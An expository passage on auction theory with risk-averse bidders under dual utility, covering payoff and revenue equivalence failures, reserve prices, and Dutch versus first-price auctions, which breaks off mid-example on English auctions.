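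Constant risk aversion is not enough either. Take a bidder with mean-dispersion preferences and r = 1, which agree with φ(p) = p² on two-outcome lotteries. First-price and all-pay auctions expose her only to such lotteries, so her payoff at a value of 0.8 is again 0.171. In the second-price auction, her gain can take many values. Its mean is 0.32 and its average distance from the mean is 0.2304. She values it at the mean minus half that distance, or about 0.205, so she prefers the second-price auction. A bidder with dual utility and φ(p) = p² is indifferent.

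### When winning and losing are equally good

A full-insurance mechanism leaves a truthful bidder with the same payoff whether she wins or loses. Gershkov and colleagues point out that Riley and Samuelson's "Santa Claus" auction is one. In the version for two bidders with uniform values, anyone who bids b ≥ 1/2 receives (b² − 1/4)/2 from the seller, and the higher bidder also gets the object and pays her bid. A winner who bid her value pays exactly what the object is worth to her, so her payoff is the sum she would have received had she lost.

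A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 has the same allocation as the Santa Claus auction. A risk-neutral bidder with a value of 0.8 gets 0.195 from either. A bidder with the same value and φ(p) = p² also bids her value in both, but she gets 0.195 from the Santa Claus auction, where she bears no risk, and only 0.129 from the second-price auction. Payoff equivalence therefore fails, even though the seller still earns 5/12 from each auction because no one's bid has changed.

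She also loses more than a risk-neutral bidder if her bid is slightly too low or too high. Suppose she bids 0.79 instead of 0.80 in the Santa Claus auction. Her certain payment falls to 0.1870, and she gets a 0.79 chance of an extra 0.01, which is worth 0.0062 to her. Overall, she is about 0.0017 worse off. If she bids 0.81, her certain payment rises to 0.2031, but she has a 0.81 chance of losing 0.01. She gives this loss a weight of 1 − 0.19², or about 0.96, and ends up about 0.0016 worse off. A risk-neutral bidder would lose only 0.00005 from either mistake. This is because her payoff, as a function of her bid, has a kink at its maximum, while the risk-neutral bidder's is smooth there. The seller could make the payments rise a little more or less steeply with her bid without changing which bid is best for her, so incentive compatibility leaves him some freedom in choosing them.

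To find out how much freedom, take any full-insurance mechanism and two values s < θ. If the bidder of value θ reports s, she gets V(s) for certain and an extra θ − s with probability Q(s). Under constant risk aversion that is worth V(s) + (θ − s)g(Q(s)), where g is the binary-lottery weight. If the bidder of value s reports θ, she gets V(θ) for certain but loses θ − s with probability Q(θ). This is the same as losing θ − s for certain and getting it back with probability 1 − Q(θ), so it is worth V(θ) − (θ − s)[1 − g(1 − Q(θ))]. Neither bidder may gain from her false report, and therefore

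(θ − s)g(Q(s)) ≤ V(θ) − V(s) ≤ (θ − s)[1 − g(1 − Q(θ))].

For risk-neutral bidders, dividing by θ − s and letting s approach θ squeezed the slope to a single number. Here the two ends do not meet:

g(Q(θ)) ≤ V′(θ) ≤ 1 − g(1 − Q(θ)).

Bidders want to imitate lower values if V rises more slowly than the lower bound, and higher values if it rises faster than the upper bound. With φ(p) = p², the gap between the bounds is 2Q(1 − Q), which is largest at Q = 1/2, where the slope of V can lie anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. For Gul's disappointment-averse bidder with β = 1, the range at Q = 1/2 is 1/3 to 2/3. The gap is zero when the bidder is certain to win or certain to lose, because a misreport exposes her to no risk.

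The same bounds apply to any incentive compatible mechanism, with or without insurance. A bidder who misreports gets the lottery meant for a bidder with the value she reports, plus a second lottery that pays or costs her the difference between her true and reported values when she wins. If she has constant risk aversion and a taste for diversification, she values the two lotteries together at no less than the sum of their separate values. She therefore has at least as strong an incentive to misreport as under full insurance, so the two inequalities still follow.

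Gershkov and colleagues also show that under full insurance the bounds are sufficient if Q is non-decreasing. Consider a bidder of value θ who reports a lower value s. She gives up V(θ) − V(s), the area under V′ between s and θ, and gains a lottery worth (θ − s)g(Q(s)). At every x between s and θ,

V′(x) ≥ g(Q(x)) ≥ g(Q(s)),

so what she gives up is at least as large as what she gains. For a report above θ the argument runs the same way with the upper bound. The seller can therefore pick any slope within the range at each value, insure the bidders, and rely on truthful reports.

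The seller can even have bidders with higher values win less often. Suppose bidders with values below 1/2 win with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.2, which is feasible with two bidders. Under φ(p) = p², the lower bound on the slope of V for the low-value bidders is 0.36, and so is the upper bound for the high-value bidders. The seller can therefore use full insurance with V(θ) = 0.36θ. A bidder with a value of 0.8 gets 0.288 if she reports truthfully. If she reports 0.4, she gets 0.144 for certain plus a 0.6 chance of a further 0.4, which she values at 0.144, so she gains nothing by lying. A bidder with a value of 0.4 who reports 0.8 also gains nothing. If bidders were risk-neutral, incentive compatibility would rule out this allocation.

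All of this relies on first-order risk aversion. An insured bidder who misreports her value by ε takes on a risk of size ε. With smooth expected utility, the premium for that risk shrinks faster than ε, so V′(θ) = Q(θ) in any full-insurance mechanism.

### Which condition of the envelope theorem fails

Milgrom and Segal's envelope theorem allows any set of choices, but it requires a person's payoff from the choice she actually makes to be differentiable in the parameter. In the auction, the choice is the report and the parameter is the true value θ. For a fixed report s in a full-insurance mechanism, the payoff rises with θ at a rate of 1 − g(1 − Q(s)) while θ is below s, because winning is then the worse outcome. Above s, winning is the better outcome, and the rate drops to g(Q(s)). The payoff therefore has no derivative at θ = s, where the report is truthful.

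Under full insurance, every bidder who could either win or lose is at a kink. Kinks at only a few values would not matter, because V is an integral and a few points do not affect it. It also matters that the kink points upwards, like the ridge of a roof. V(θ) is the most a bidder can get from any report, so its graph touches the payoff from the report s at θ = s and lies on or above it everywhere else. At an upward kink, V can do this with many different slopes. If the kink pointed downwards, no smooth curve could touch the payoff at the corner and stay above it on both sides.

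*Mechanism design without revenue equivalence* (Carbajal and Ely, 2013) studies this problem in general. Agents pay money for an alternative, such as a quantity of some good, and its value to an agent may have kinks as a function of her private information. In one example, an agent of type θ gains θ from each unit up to a quantity of θ and loses θ on each unit beyond it. It is efficient to give her exactly θ units, which are worth θ² to her. She will report truthfully whether the planner gives her the units for free or charges her θ²/2, but her payoff is θ² in the first case and θ²/2 in the second. The two schemes have the same allocation and both give the lowest type, 0, a payoff of zero, but the payoffs of all other types differ.

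With the quantity fixed, the slope of an agent's valuation falls from 3θ to θ at the kink as her type rises. The two payment rules give payoffs with slopes of 2θ and θ, both within that range. Carbajal and Ely show that an incentive compatible payoff must be the integral of some slope between the one-sided slopes of the valuation. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the payoff had a slope of 3θ, the planner would have to pay each agent θ²/2 on top of the good. An agent of type 0, who is indifferent to the good, would then claim to be of type 1 and collect 1/2. Carbajal and Ely therefore add a condition called integral monotonicity. For any two types, the integral of the chosen slope between them must lie between the difference in their valuations of the lower type's alternative and the difference in their valuations of the higher type's alternative.

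A full-insurance auction fits their model if each report s is treated as giving the bidder a sure payment of V(s) and a probability Q(s) of having to buy the object at price s. Under constant risk aversion, the sure payment adds to the value of the possible purchase, as money does in their model. Integral monotonicity then becomes the double inequality for V(θ) − V(s), and a non-decreasing Q guarantees this inequality for every slope within the bounds.

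Carbajal and Ely argue that kinks matter because the planner chooses the allocation, and efficient or profitable choices often put a whole range of types at their kinks. They also show that equivalence holds if valuations are convex or differentiable in the type, or if there are only finitely many alternatives. Convex valuations can have kinks, but only of the valley kind.

### A payoff-equivalence theorem and its correction

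The dependence on payments is easy to overlook. *Utility Equivalence in Sealed Bid Auctions and the Dual Theory of Choice* (Volij, 1999) claimed that bidders with dual utility and independent, identically distributed values are indifferent among a large family of auctions that includes the standard ones. The published version, *Payoff equivalence in sealed bid auctions and the dual theory of choice* (*Economics Letters*, 2002), states the result for risk-averse buyers with independent values.

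Gershkov and colleagues accepted this in their 2020 draft and described the family as a class of mechanisms with deterministic allocation and payments. They also made a similar claim, that V′(θ) = g(Q(θ)) in every full-insurance mechanism. The Santa Claus auction is a counterexample to that claim. It is also a counterexample to payoff equivalence for all deterministic mechanisms, because the seller does not randomise but bidders get a higher payoff than in the second-price auction with the same allocation.

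By November 2021 Gershkov and colleagues had replaced the formula with the two bounds. They wrote that Volij's result was not correct and thanked a referee for alerting them to the problem. They explain that in a full-insurance mechanism, a bidder faces a possible gain if she under-reports and a possible loss if she over-reports, and she gives the loss more weight. A single formula for the slope treats the two alike. Their optimal auction did not change, because the seller wants to leave bidders as little as possible and therefore chooses the lower bound, which is the slope they had originally used.

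*Payoff equivalence in sealed bid auctions and the dual theory of choice*, published in *Economics Letters* in February 2025, corrects the mistake in the 2002 article and shows payoff equivalence for a family of auctions when risk-averse bidders have dual utility. The ranking argument gives a simple sufficient condition for payoff equivalence. Two auctions with the same allocation and the same payoff for a bidder with the lowest possible value are equally good for every bidder if, in both auctions, a truthful bidder is always strictly better off winning than losing.

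## Revenue in first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions

Two auctions can be equally good for every bidder and still earn the seller different amounts. With risk-neutral bidders this cannot happen, because of link (b) in Myerson's derivation: whatever part of the object's expected value a bidder does not keep, she pays. But a risk-averse bidder's payoff is smaller than her expected gain. The difference is her risk premium R(θ). Her payoff is therefore

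V(θ) = θQ(θ) − T(θ) − R(θ).

Solving for T(θ) and adding up over bidders and values gives

revenue = surplus − bidders' payoffs − risk premia,

where the surplus is the expected value of the object to whoever gets it. Nobody receives the risk premia. A bidder who faces less risk would pay more, and a seller who exposes her to risk gives up that money.

In first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions without a reserve, the highest value wins, so the surplus is the same. Bidders' payoffs are also the same, because winning is always better than losing. Revenue can therefore differ only through the risk premia. If a format reduces the premia, the seller gets the whole reduction, because bidders bid more when the format is less risky.

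### What the bidders bid

Let G(θ) = F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹ be the probability that all of a bidder's rivals have values below θ. If the highest value wins, a bidder with value θ wins with probability G(θ), and her payoff in all three formats is the integral of φ(G(t)) from 0 to θ.

In a second-price auction she bids θ, whatever her φ.

In a first-price auction she gains θ − b(θ) with probability G(θ) and otherwise nothing, which is worth φ(G(θ))[θ − b(θ)] to her. Setting this equal to her payoff gives the bid

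b(θ) = θ − ∫₀^θ φ(G(t)) dt / φ(G(θ)).

This shortcut assumes that an equilibrium with increasing bids exists. *Dual Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First- and Second-Price Auctions* (Li, Lu and O'Keefe, 2025) derives the formula without that assumption, by solving the differential equation for a bidder's best choice and checking that no other bid does better. In the running example, a bidder with value θ bids 2θ/3. If they instead bid like someone with value s, they would get s²(θ − 2s/3). The derivative with respect to s is 2s(θ − s), which is positive when s is below θ and negative when it is above, so the maximum is at s = θ.

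In an all-pay auction she pays her bid for certain and has a chance G(θ) of an object worth θ. Dual utility values this at φ(G(θ))θ minus the bid, so the bid must be

φ(G(θ))θ − ∫₀^θ φ(G(t)) dt,

or 2θ³/3 in the example. It is φ(G(θ)) times the first-price bid. A risk-neutral bidder would bid θ²/2, so dual risk aversion lowers the all-pay bid for values below 3/4 and raises it for values above.

In a first-price auction, a risk-neutral bidder bids the average of her highest rival's value, given that it is below her own. A bidder with dual utility also bids this average, but calculated as if the highest rival's value had the distribution φ(G) instead of G. For φ(p) = p², this squares G, which has the same effect as doubling the number of rivals. Each of the two bidders in the example therefore bids 2θ/3, as a risk-neutral bidder would against two rivals.

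### Who bears how much risk

A bidder with a value of 0.8 has a payoff of 0.171 in every format. On average she pays 0.427 in the first-price auction, 0.341 in the all-pay auction and 0.320 in the second-price auction. Averaging payments over all values and adding them up for the two bidders gives the following totals.

| Format | Surplus | Bidders' payoffs | Risk premia | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
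| First-price | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 4/9 |
| Second-price | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| All-pay | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In the first-price and all-pay auctions, the only risk a bidder faces is losing. Her premium is the difference between her payoffs from winning and losing, multiplied by p − φ(p), where p is her chance of winning. This difference is θ/3 in the first-price auction, where she pays her bid only if she wins. It is θ in the all-pay auction, where she pays her bid either way, so her premium is three times as large. In the second-price auction she also faces a random price. A bidder with a value of 1 is certain to win, so she has no premium in the other two formats, but the random price gives her a premium of 1/6 here.

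The tie between the second-price and all-pay auctions is a coincidence. If φ(p) = pᵏ, the second-price auction still earns 1/3, while the all-pay auction earns 2k/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is more than 1/3 for k between 1 and 2 and less for k above 2. A bidder's expected payment is φ(G(θ))b(θ) in the all-pay auction and G(θ)b(θ) in the first-price auction, so the all-pay auction never earns more than the first-price auction when φ(p) ≤ p.

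With more bidders the all-pay auction falls far behind. For uniform values and φ(p) = p², revenue is as follows.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.818 | 0.474 |

As the number of bidders grows, revenue approaches 1 in the first-price and second-price auctions but only 1/2 in the all-pay auction. Competition leaves bidders with almost no surplus, so a bidder with probability p of winning an object worth nearly 1 to her pays about p² in the all-pay auction. In the first-price auction she pays nearly 1 with probability p, so her expected payment is about p.

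Results are less clear-cut under expected utility. *All-Pay Auctions with Weakly Risk-Averse Buyers* shows that slightly risk-averse expected-utility bidders are worse off in an all-pay auction than in a first-price auction, while the seller may earn more or less. One result closely parallels the dual-utility case. Bidders with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a gamble does not depend on their wealth, are indifferent between first-price and second-price auctions, although they pay more on average in the first-price auction. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) credits this result to Steven Matthews.

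### When the first-price auction earns more

The first-price auction earns at least as much as the second-price auction whenever φ(p)/p is increasing. The proof is short. If φ(p)/p is increasing and t is below θ, then

φ(G(t))/φ(G(θ)) ≤ G(t)/G(θ).

Integrating both sides over t shows that a bidder subtracts no more from her value than a risk-neutral bidder would, so she bids at least as much. With risk-neutral bidders, the first-price and second-price auctions would earn the same revenue, and second-price bids do not depend on φ. The first-price auction therefore earns at least as much as the second-price auction, and strictly more if φ(p)/p is strictly increasing.

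Armantier and Treich (2009), in *Star-Shaped Probability Weighting Functions and Overbidding in First-Price Auctions*, call such a function star-shaped. They prove that star-shaped weighting also raises first-price bids under rank-dependent utility with a concave u. A lottery that pays 1/p with probability p and otherwise nothing has mean 1 for every p, and a dual-utility agent values it at φ(p)/p. If φ is star-shaped, she values the lottery less as p falls and the prize grows.

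Every convex φ is star-shaped, and every star-shaped φ satisfies φ(p) ≤ p, so the agent values no lottery above its mean. The condition φ(p) ≤ p alone does not guarantee the revenue ranking. Suppose φ(p) equals p up to 1/2, stays just above 1/2 until p is almost 1, and then rises steeply to 1. In the two-bidder example, bidders with values below 1/2 bid θ/2, as if they were risk-neutral. Nearly all the others bid about 1/4, because they give almost no weight to the extra probability of winning from a higher bid. The first-price auction earns about 0.23 and the second-price auction earns 1/3.

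The inverse-S-shaped functions of prospect theory are not star-shaped either, because φ(p)/p falls when p is small. Baba (2018), in *Prospect theory in auctions*, finds that with these functions, bidders with low values bid less than expected-utility maximisers in a first-price auction, and bidders with very high values bid more. In her simulations, the first-price auction raises the most revenue if bidders treat winning as a single event, and the least if they think of it as beating each rival separately. Of the 180 students she interviewed, 89% treated winning as a single event.

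For bidders with constant risk aversion, the ranking does not require dual utility. They face only two-outcome lotteries in a first-price auction, so the bid formula and the proof still hold when the binary-lottery weight g replaces φ. For disappointment aversion, mean-dispersion preferences and Kőszegi–Rabin loss aversion, g(p)/p is increasing in the risk-averse range. It is also increasing for an agent who uses the most pessimistic of several convex weighting functions, because it is then a minimum of increasing functions.

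### Che and Gale's benchmark bidder

So far all bidders have had the same preferences. If preferences differ, a very risk-averse bidder may outbid someone with a higher value in a first-price auction but not in a second-price auction. The two auctions can then allocate the good differently, so we cannot rank their revenues by comparing payoffs and premia at a fixed surplus.

Che and Gale (2006), in *Revenue Comparisons for Auctions When Bidders Have Arbitrary Types*, avoid this problem by imagining a risk-neutral "benchmark" bidder with unlimited funds who competes against n − 1 of the actual bidders. For each actual bid, they find the value that would lead the benchmark bidder to bid the same amount. This turns the distribution of bids into a distribution of benchmark values. The seller's revenue depends only on the bids, so it is the same as if n risk-neutral bidders with these values had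 made them. In a first-price or second-price auction, expected revenue is at least the expected second-highest of n benchmark values, and equals it if every bid is a best response for some benchmark value. Two auctions can then be compared through their distributions of benchmark values.

In the running example's second-price auction, the benchmark value equals the bid, which is the bidder's true value. In the first-price auction, actual bids are uniform between 0 and 2/3, so a bid of b wins with probability 3b/2. A benchmark bidder of value v maximises (3b/2)(v − b) by bidding v/2, so she would bid 2θ/3 if her value were 4θ/3. The seller therefore earns as much as he would from two risk-neutral bidders with values uniform between 0 and 4/3. His expected revenue is 4/9, the average of the lower of two such values.

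Che and Gale prove that when bidders are risk averse, the benchmark value corresponding to a first-price bid is never below the same bidder's bid in a second-price auction. The first-price auction therefore earns at least as much. They first prove this for expected-utility maximisers, who may differ in their values, their risk aversion and the terms on which they can borrow. Limited funds also favour the first-price auction, because a buyer who finds that each additional dollar costs more to raise prefers a moderate price to a gamble between a low and a high one.

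They then extend the ranking to bidders who do not maximise expected utility. Their main condition is that preferences be Gateaux differentiable. This means that if we mix a small probability of a new lottery into the lottery a bidder already faces, the change in how she values it is approximately a change in expected utility. This local utility function can depend on the lottery she started with, so her preferences as a whole need not satisfy the independence axiom. A bidder is risk averse if all her local utility functions are concave.

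The proof considers a bidder who usually makes her best bid but, with a very small probability, makes a slightly less attractive one. The switch cannot help her, and because its probability is so small, its effect depends only on her local utility function. Che and Gale can therefore reuse the inequalities from the expected-utility case.

Rank-dependent preferences qualify if the weighting function is differentiable, as φ(p) = p² is. The preferences of an agent who uses the most pessimistic of several weighting functions may not qualify, because they have kinks where two of these functions give a lottery the same value. The theorem also assumes that bidders' characteristics are independent draws from one distribution, that the object is worth a known sum of money to each bidder, and that the first-price auction has a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies.

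When bidders differ, they are no longer all indifferent between the two auctions. Suppose a risk-neutral bidder with a value of 0.8 faces a rival who bids 2θ/3. In the first-price auction she bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.6 and expects to gain 0.24. In the second-price auction she expects to gain 0.32. Her rival's risk aversion hurts her only in the first-price auction, where it makes him bid more. Che and Gale point out that Matthews's indifference result also fails when bidders differ in risk aversion.

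### The best auction that pays losers nothing

In their 2020 draft, Gershkov and colleagues consider every mechanism in which the seller never pays a losing bidder and awards the object to the bidder with the highest value if that value is above some threshold. They show that a first-price auction with a suitable reserve price earns the most in this class. They assume that bidders have the same convex φ and the same distribution of values, with an increasing hazard rate f/(1 − F).

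The proof starts from any mechanism in the class and improves it in two steps. The first removes randomness from the payments. For each report, the seller replaces a winner's random payment with a fixed one that leaves a truthful bidder's payoff unchanged, and does the same for a loser's payment. A risk-averse bidder accepts a higher average payment in exchange for certainty, so revenue does not fall. Misreporting does not become more attractive, because fixed payments cannot hedge the risk that a misreport adds.

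The second step abolishes charges for losers. Suppose a bidder wins with probability 0.8 and has φ(p) = p², so that winning has a decision weight of 0.64 and losing has one of 0.36. If the seller charges her one cent less when she loses, he gives up 0.2 cents on average. He can then charge her 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625 cents more when she wins without making her worse off, and this brings in 0.45 cents. The exchange is profitable whenever φ(p) is below p. Repeating it until losers pay nothing leaves a mechanism in which the winner pays a fixed sum that depends only on her own report, as in a first-price auction. (The same arithmetic would also favour paying losers, which this class of mechanisms forbids.)

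The result explains why second-price and all-pay auctions raise less revenue. The first step would remove the randomness in the second-price auction's price, and the second step would stop the all-pay auction from charging losers.

### The reserve price

With a reserve of r, only bidders with values of at least r take part, and the integral in the first-price bid starts at r instead of 0. In the running example the bid becomes

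b(θ) = 2θ/3 + r³/(3θ²),

and expected revenue is

4/9 − (4/9)r³ − (2/3)r³ ln r.

The derivative is −2r²(1 + ln r), so revenue is largest at r = 1/e ≈ 0.37, where it is about 0.456. The draft by Gershkov and colleagues gives 4/9 for two bidders, which is the revenue without a reserve. The seller keeps the object with probability 1/e², or about 14%, compared with 25% under Myerson's reserve of 1/2.

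| Auction | Reserve | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0 | 0.333 |
| Second-price | 1/2 | 0.417 |
| First-price | 0 | 0.444 |
| First-price | 1/2 | 0.447 |
| First-price | 1/e | 0.456 |

A first-price auction without a reserve raises more revenue here than a second-price auction with its best reserve. That reserve remains 1/2 because second-price bids do not depend on φ.

Raising the reserve loses sales to bidders with values just below it, and this loss does not depend on their risk aversion. It also makes everyone above the reserve bid more, but Li and colleagues show that risk aversion weakens this response. Raising the reserve by one cent raises the bid of a bidder with value θ by φ(G(r))/φ(G(θ)) cents. For a reserve of 0.5 and a value of 0.8, that is 0.39 cents in the example, compared with 0.625 cents for a risk-neutral bidder. The seller therefore sets a lower reserve in a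 first-price auction when bidders are risk averse. If revenue has a single peak as the reserve varies, he lowers the reserve further as their risk aversion increases.

This reserve depends on the number of bidders, unlike Myerson's. Gershkov and colleagues calculate that with uniform values, φ(p) = p² and three or more bidders, the best reserve is zero. With three bidders, a seller who slightly raises a reserve of r loses revenue from missed sales at a rate proportional to r³ and gains revenue from higher bids at a rate proportional to r³ − r⁴, so raising the reserve never increases revenue. Riley and Samuelson's argument that a small reserve is always worthwhile therefore depends on risk neutrality. With three bidders, the first-price auction with no reserve earns 0.6, while a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns 0.53.

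### A seller who also dislikes risk

So far the seller has been risk-neutral. Li and colleagues also give the seller dual utility, with his own convex weighting function. He then puts extra weight on the worst outcome, failing to sell, and sets a lower reserve in both formats than a risk-neutral seller would. Their proof for the first-price auction requires the marginal benefit of raising the reserve to change sign only once.

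Applying their formulas to the running example gives the following optimal reserves, where "risk-averse" means φ(p) = p² for whoever it describes.

| Seller | Bidders | Second-price reserve | First-price reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | 0.414 | 0.366 |
| Risk-averse | Risk-averse | 0.414 | 0.244 |

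A risk-averse seller sets a lower reserve in the first-price auction even if the bidders are risk-neutral. Li and colleagues prove this in general, provided the marginal benefit of a higher reserve changes sign only once in at least one of the two formats.

They also prove that a risk-averse seller prefers the first-price auction at any given reserve price. If bidders are risk neutral, both auctions earn the same revenue on average, but revenue varies less in the first-price auction. Risk-averse bidders bid more than risk-neutral bidders in the first-price auction and the same in the second-price auction, which gives the seller a further reason to prefer the first-price auction.

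These conclusions resemble what Audrey Hu, Steven Matthews and Liang Zou found for expected utility in 2010. *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions* (2025) likewise shows that an expected-utility seller lowers his reserve as he becomes more risk averse. But under expected utility, first-price bids usually have no explicit formula, which makes the best reserve hard to compute. Dual utility gives an explicit formula for the bids, so a seller who knows φ and F can find his best reserve by solving a single equation.

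## Open auctions, commitment and the revelation principle

A bidder decides once in a sealed-bid auction, but in a Dutch auction, where the seller starts at a high price and lowers it until somebody buys, she decides again at every price. Each price that passes without a buyer also rules out rivals with high values. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to change her plan as the price falls, but a bidder who weights probabilities non-linearly may.

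Nakajima (2011), in *First-price auctions, Dutch auctions, and buy-it-now prices with Allais paradox bidders*, gives the example of a bidder who has a 50% chance of winning at a price of $500 and a 40% chance at $400, and who prefers to try for $400. In a Dutch auction she therefore plans to wait. But if the price falls to $500 and the object is still unsold, she can buy it at once or wait for an 80% chance of getting it for $400, and she now prefers to buy at once.

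If the object is worth 780 dollars to her, these preferences fit the function φ(p) = p/2 + p²/2, which produced the common ratio effect earlier.

| When she decides | Value of aiming for 500 | Value of aiming for 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the auction | φ(0.5) × 280 = 105.0 | φ(0.4) × 380 = 106.4 |
| When the price reaches 500 | φ(1) × 280 = 280.0 | φ(0.8) × 380 = 273.6 |

Both probabilities have doubled. Under expected utility, this could not change which option has the higher value, but here the value of the safer option grows faster.

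### Committed, naive and sophisticated bidders

The second row of the table assumes that the bidder ignores the ways in which the auction might already have ended. Mark Machina argued in 1989 that someone who violates independence has no reason to ignore them. He gave the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has landed, she does not want to toss it again, although the choice is the same, because the loser has already had a fair chance. A bidder who reasons like this is a committed bidder because she keeps to her plan, as is one who leaves binding instructions with an agent.

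Without commitment, a bidder re-evaluates her options at each price, using the probabilities that apply from then on. If she is naive, she makes the plan she now likes best and doesn't foresee that she will abandon it. If she is sophisticated, she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra called sophisticated bidders behaviourally consistent.

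In another of Nakajima's examples, committed, naive and sophisticated bidders all behave differently. The price falls from 3 dollars to 2 and then to 1. At 3, the bidder would most like to wait for a quarter chance of buying at 1. Her second choice is to buy immediately at 3, and her third is to wait for a half chance of buying at 2. Once the price reaches 2, however, the chance of buying at 1 has risen to a half, and she would rather buy immediately than wait for it. The committed bidder waits for 1. The naive bidder also plans to wait for 1 but buys at 2, the option she liked least at the start. The sophisticated bidder foresees that she would buy at 2 if she waited, so she buys at 3.

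### Dutch and first-price auctions

A Dutch auction ends as soon as someone stops it, so a bidder cannot make her stopping price depend on what her rivals do. She can only choose a stopping price, and the bidder with the highest one wins and pays it, as in a first-price auction. The two auctions are therefore the same game for bidders who keep to their plans. This equivalence does not require risk neutrality, private values or identical distributions.

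Now suppose that bidders re-evaluate, and that a bidder with value θ stops at the price d(θ). If the price reaches d(θ), all her rivals must have values below θ. She can stop and gain θ − d(θ) for certain. Or she can wait until the price at which someone with a lower value s would stop, which is worth

φ(G(s)/G(θ)) · [θ − d(s)],

where G is again the distribution of the highest rival value. A small delay must neither help nor hurt her, so the derivative with respect to s must be zero at s = θ. With g for the density of G, this gives

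d′(θ) = φ′(1) · [g(θ)/G(θ)] · [θ − d(θ)].

Only the slope of φ at 1 appears, because a bidder deciding whether to stop would be certain to win if she did. In a first-price auction, the corresponding equation has Gφ′(G)/φ(G) in place of φ′(1). This ratio is the percentage by which the decision weight on winning falls when the winning probability falls by 1%, starting from G.

For two bidders with uniform values, the Dutch equation has the solution

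d(θ) = θφ′(1)/(1 + φ′(1)).

With φ(p) = p/2 + p²/2, the slope at p = 1 is 3/2, so the Dutch auction bid is 0.6θ. The first-price bid is θ(3 + 4θ)/(6 + 6θ), which is close to θ/2 for low values and rises to 0.583 at θ = 1. A bidder with a value of 0.8 pays 0.48 if she wins the Dutch auction and 0.459 if she wins the first-price auction.

| Format | Revenue, φ(p) = p/2 + p²/2 | Revenue, φ(p) = p² |
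|---|---|---|
| English or second-price | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| First-price | 0.380 | 0.444 |
| Dutch | 0.400 | 0.444 |

If a rival bids 0.6θ, a bidder with a value of 0.8 would like to commit before the auction to stopping at 0.472. But when the price falls to 0.48, she stops, whether she is naive or sophisticated, because stopping is then at least as good as any plan that involves waiting.

The running example's φ(p) = p² gives the same revenue in both formats, because the weight on winning falls by 2% for each 1% fall in probability, whatever the starting point. Squaring also preserves ratios, so φ(s/θ) = φ(s)/φ(θ), and news that the auction is still going multiplies the value of every plan by the same number. In these auctions the bidder is indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximiser with a square-root utility function, because ranking bids by p²(θ − b) puts them in the same order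 as ranking them by p√(θ − b).

This explains an apparent conflict with Karni's 1988 theorem that Dutch and first-price auctions are equivalent if and only if bidders maximise expected utility. The two formats involve only lotteries that pay one prize or nothing. On those lotteries p² and expected utility can agree, but they differ on lotteries with three outcomes.

Nakajima's theorem covers many more preferences than dual utility. Its two main assumptions concern a bidder who prefers a higher price with a better chance of winning to a lower price with a worse chance. The first is that any bidder with a higher value has the same preference. The second, the common ratio effect, is that the original bidder keeps this preference when both chances increase in the same proportion. For dual utility, the second assumption means that pφ′(p)/φ(p) never falls as p rises. Under these assumptions the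 Dutch auction earns at least as much as the first-price auction for every combination of values, and more for almost all of them if the common ratio effect is strict. (Nakajima assumes a positive reserve price, so the bid of 0.6θ is the limit as the reserve goes to zero.) If bidders are also risk-averse, the Dutch auction earns more than the English auction. In 1982 Robert Weber had found the opposite ranking of Dutch and first-price auctions for a class of preferences with the reverse of the common ratio effect.

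Nakajima's bidders are sophisticated. Such a bidder needs to know where she would stop next if she let the current price pass, but when the price falls continuously there is no next price. Nakajima therefore lets the price fall in steps, finds the equilibrium, and then shrinks the steps. He does not solve the naive case in general, but if rivals' strategies are held fixed, a sophisticated bidder stops at least as early as a naive one, and both stop at least as early as they would have chosen before the auction.

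The evidence on whether Dutch or first-price auctions raise more revenue is mixed. Early laboratory experiments found higher revenue in the first-price auction. In *Using field experiments to test equivalence between auction formats*, Lucking-Reiley (1999) sold collectible trading cards over the internet and found 30% higher revenue in the Dutch auction. A later laboratory experiment by Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica also found higher revenue in the Dutch auction when the price fell slowly. Nakajima suggests that bidders on a fast clock may have no time to reconsider and so carry out their original plan. But people may also buy early because waiting is tedious. To separate this explanation from the Allais effect, he proposes raising the stakes, which should make the tedium negligible while the Allais effect persists.

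For the same reason, a seller facing Allais-type bidders can gain by adding a buy-it-now price to a first-price auction. Each bidder in turn may take the object at that price, and if all decline, they bid. With expected-utility bidders and increasing virtual values, this lowers revenue because the first to accept need not have the highest value. With Allais-type bidders, it also raises bids after everyone declines. Each bidder then knows that her rivals' values are not very high, so she considers herself more likely to win and becomes less willing to risk losing. Suppose the seller sets the price a small amount ε below the highest first-price bid. Someone accepts with a probability of order ε, and the resulting change in revenue is also of order ε, so any expected loss is of order ε². Bids in the remaining cases rise by an amount of order ε, so the gain outweighs the loss when ε is small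 enough.

### English and second-price auctions

In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder remains. If bidders know their own values, Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding in the second-price auction also applies here. Each bidder should stay in until the price reaches her value, however she weights probabilities, and she has no reason to change this plan as the price rises. The English and second-price auctions therefore have the same outcome.

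The argument fails if the object is itself a lottery, such as a drilling licence. Suppose the object is a ticket that pays 1 or nothing with equal probability, and the bidder weights probabilities by φ(p) = p². If she is certain to get the ticket, it is worth 1/4 to her. She thinks her only rival is equally likely to drop out at a price of 0.1 or 0.3.

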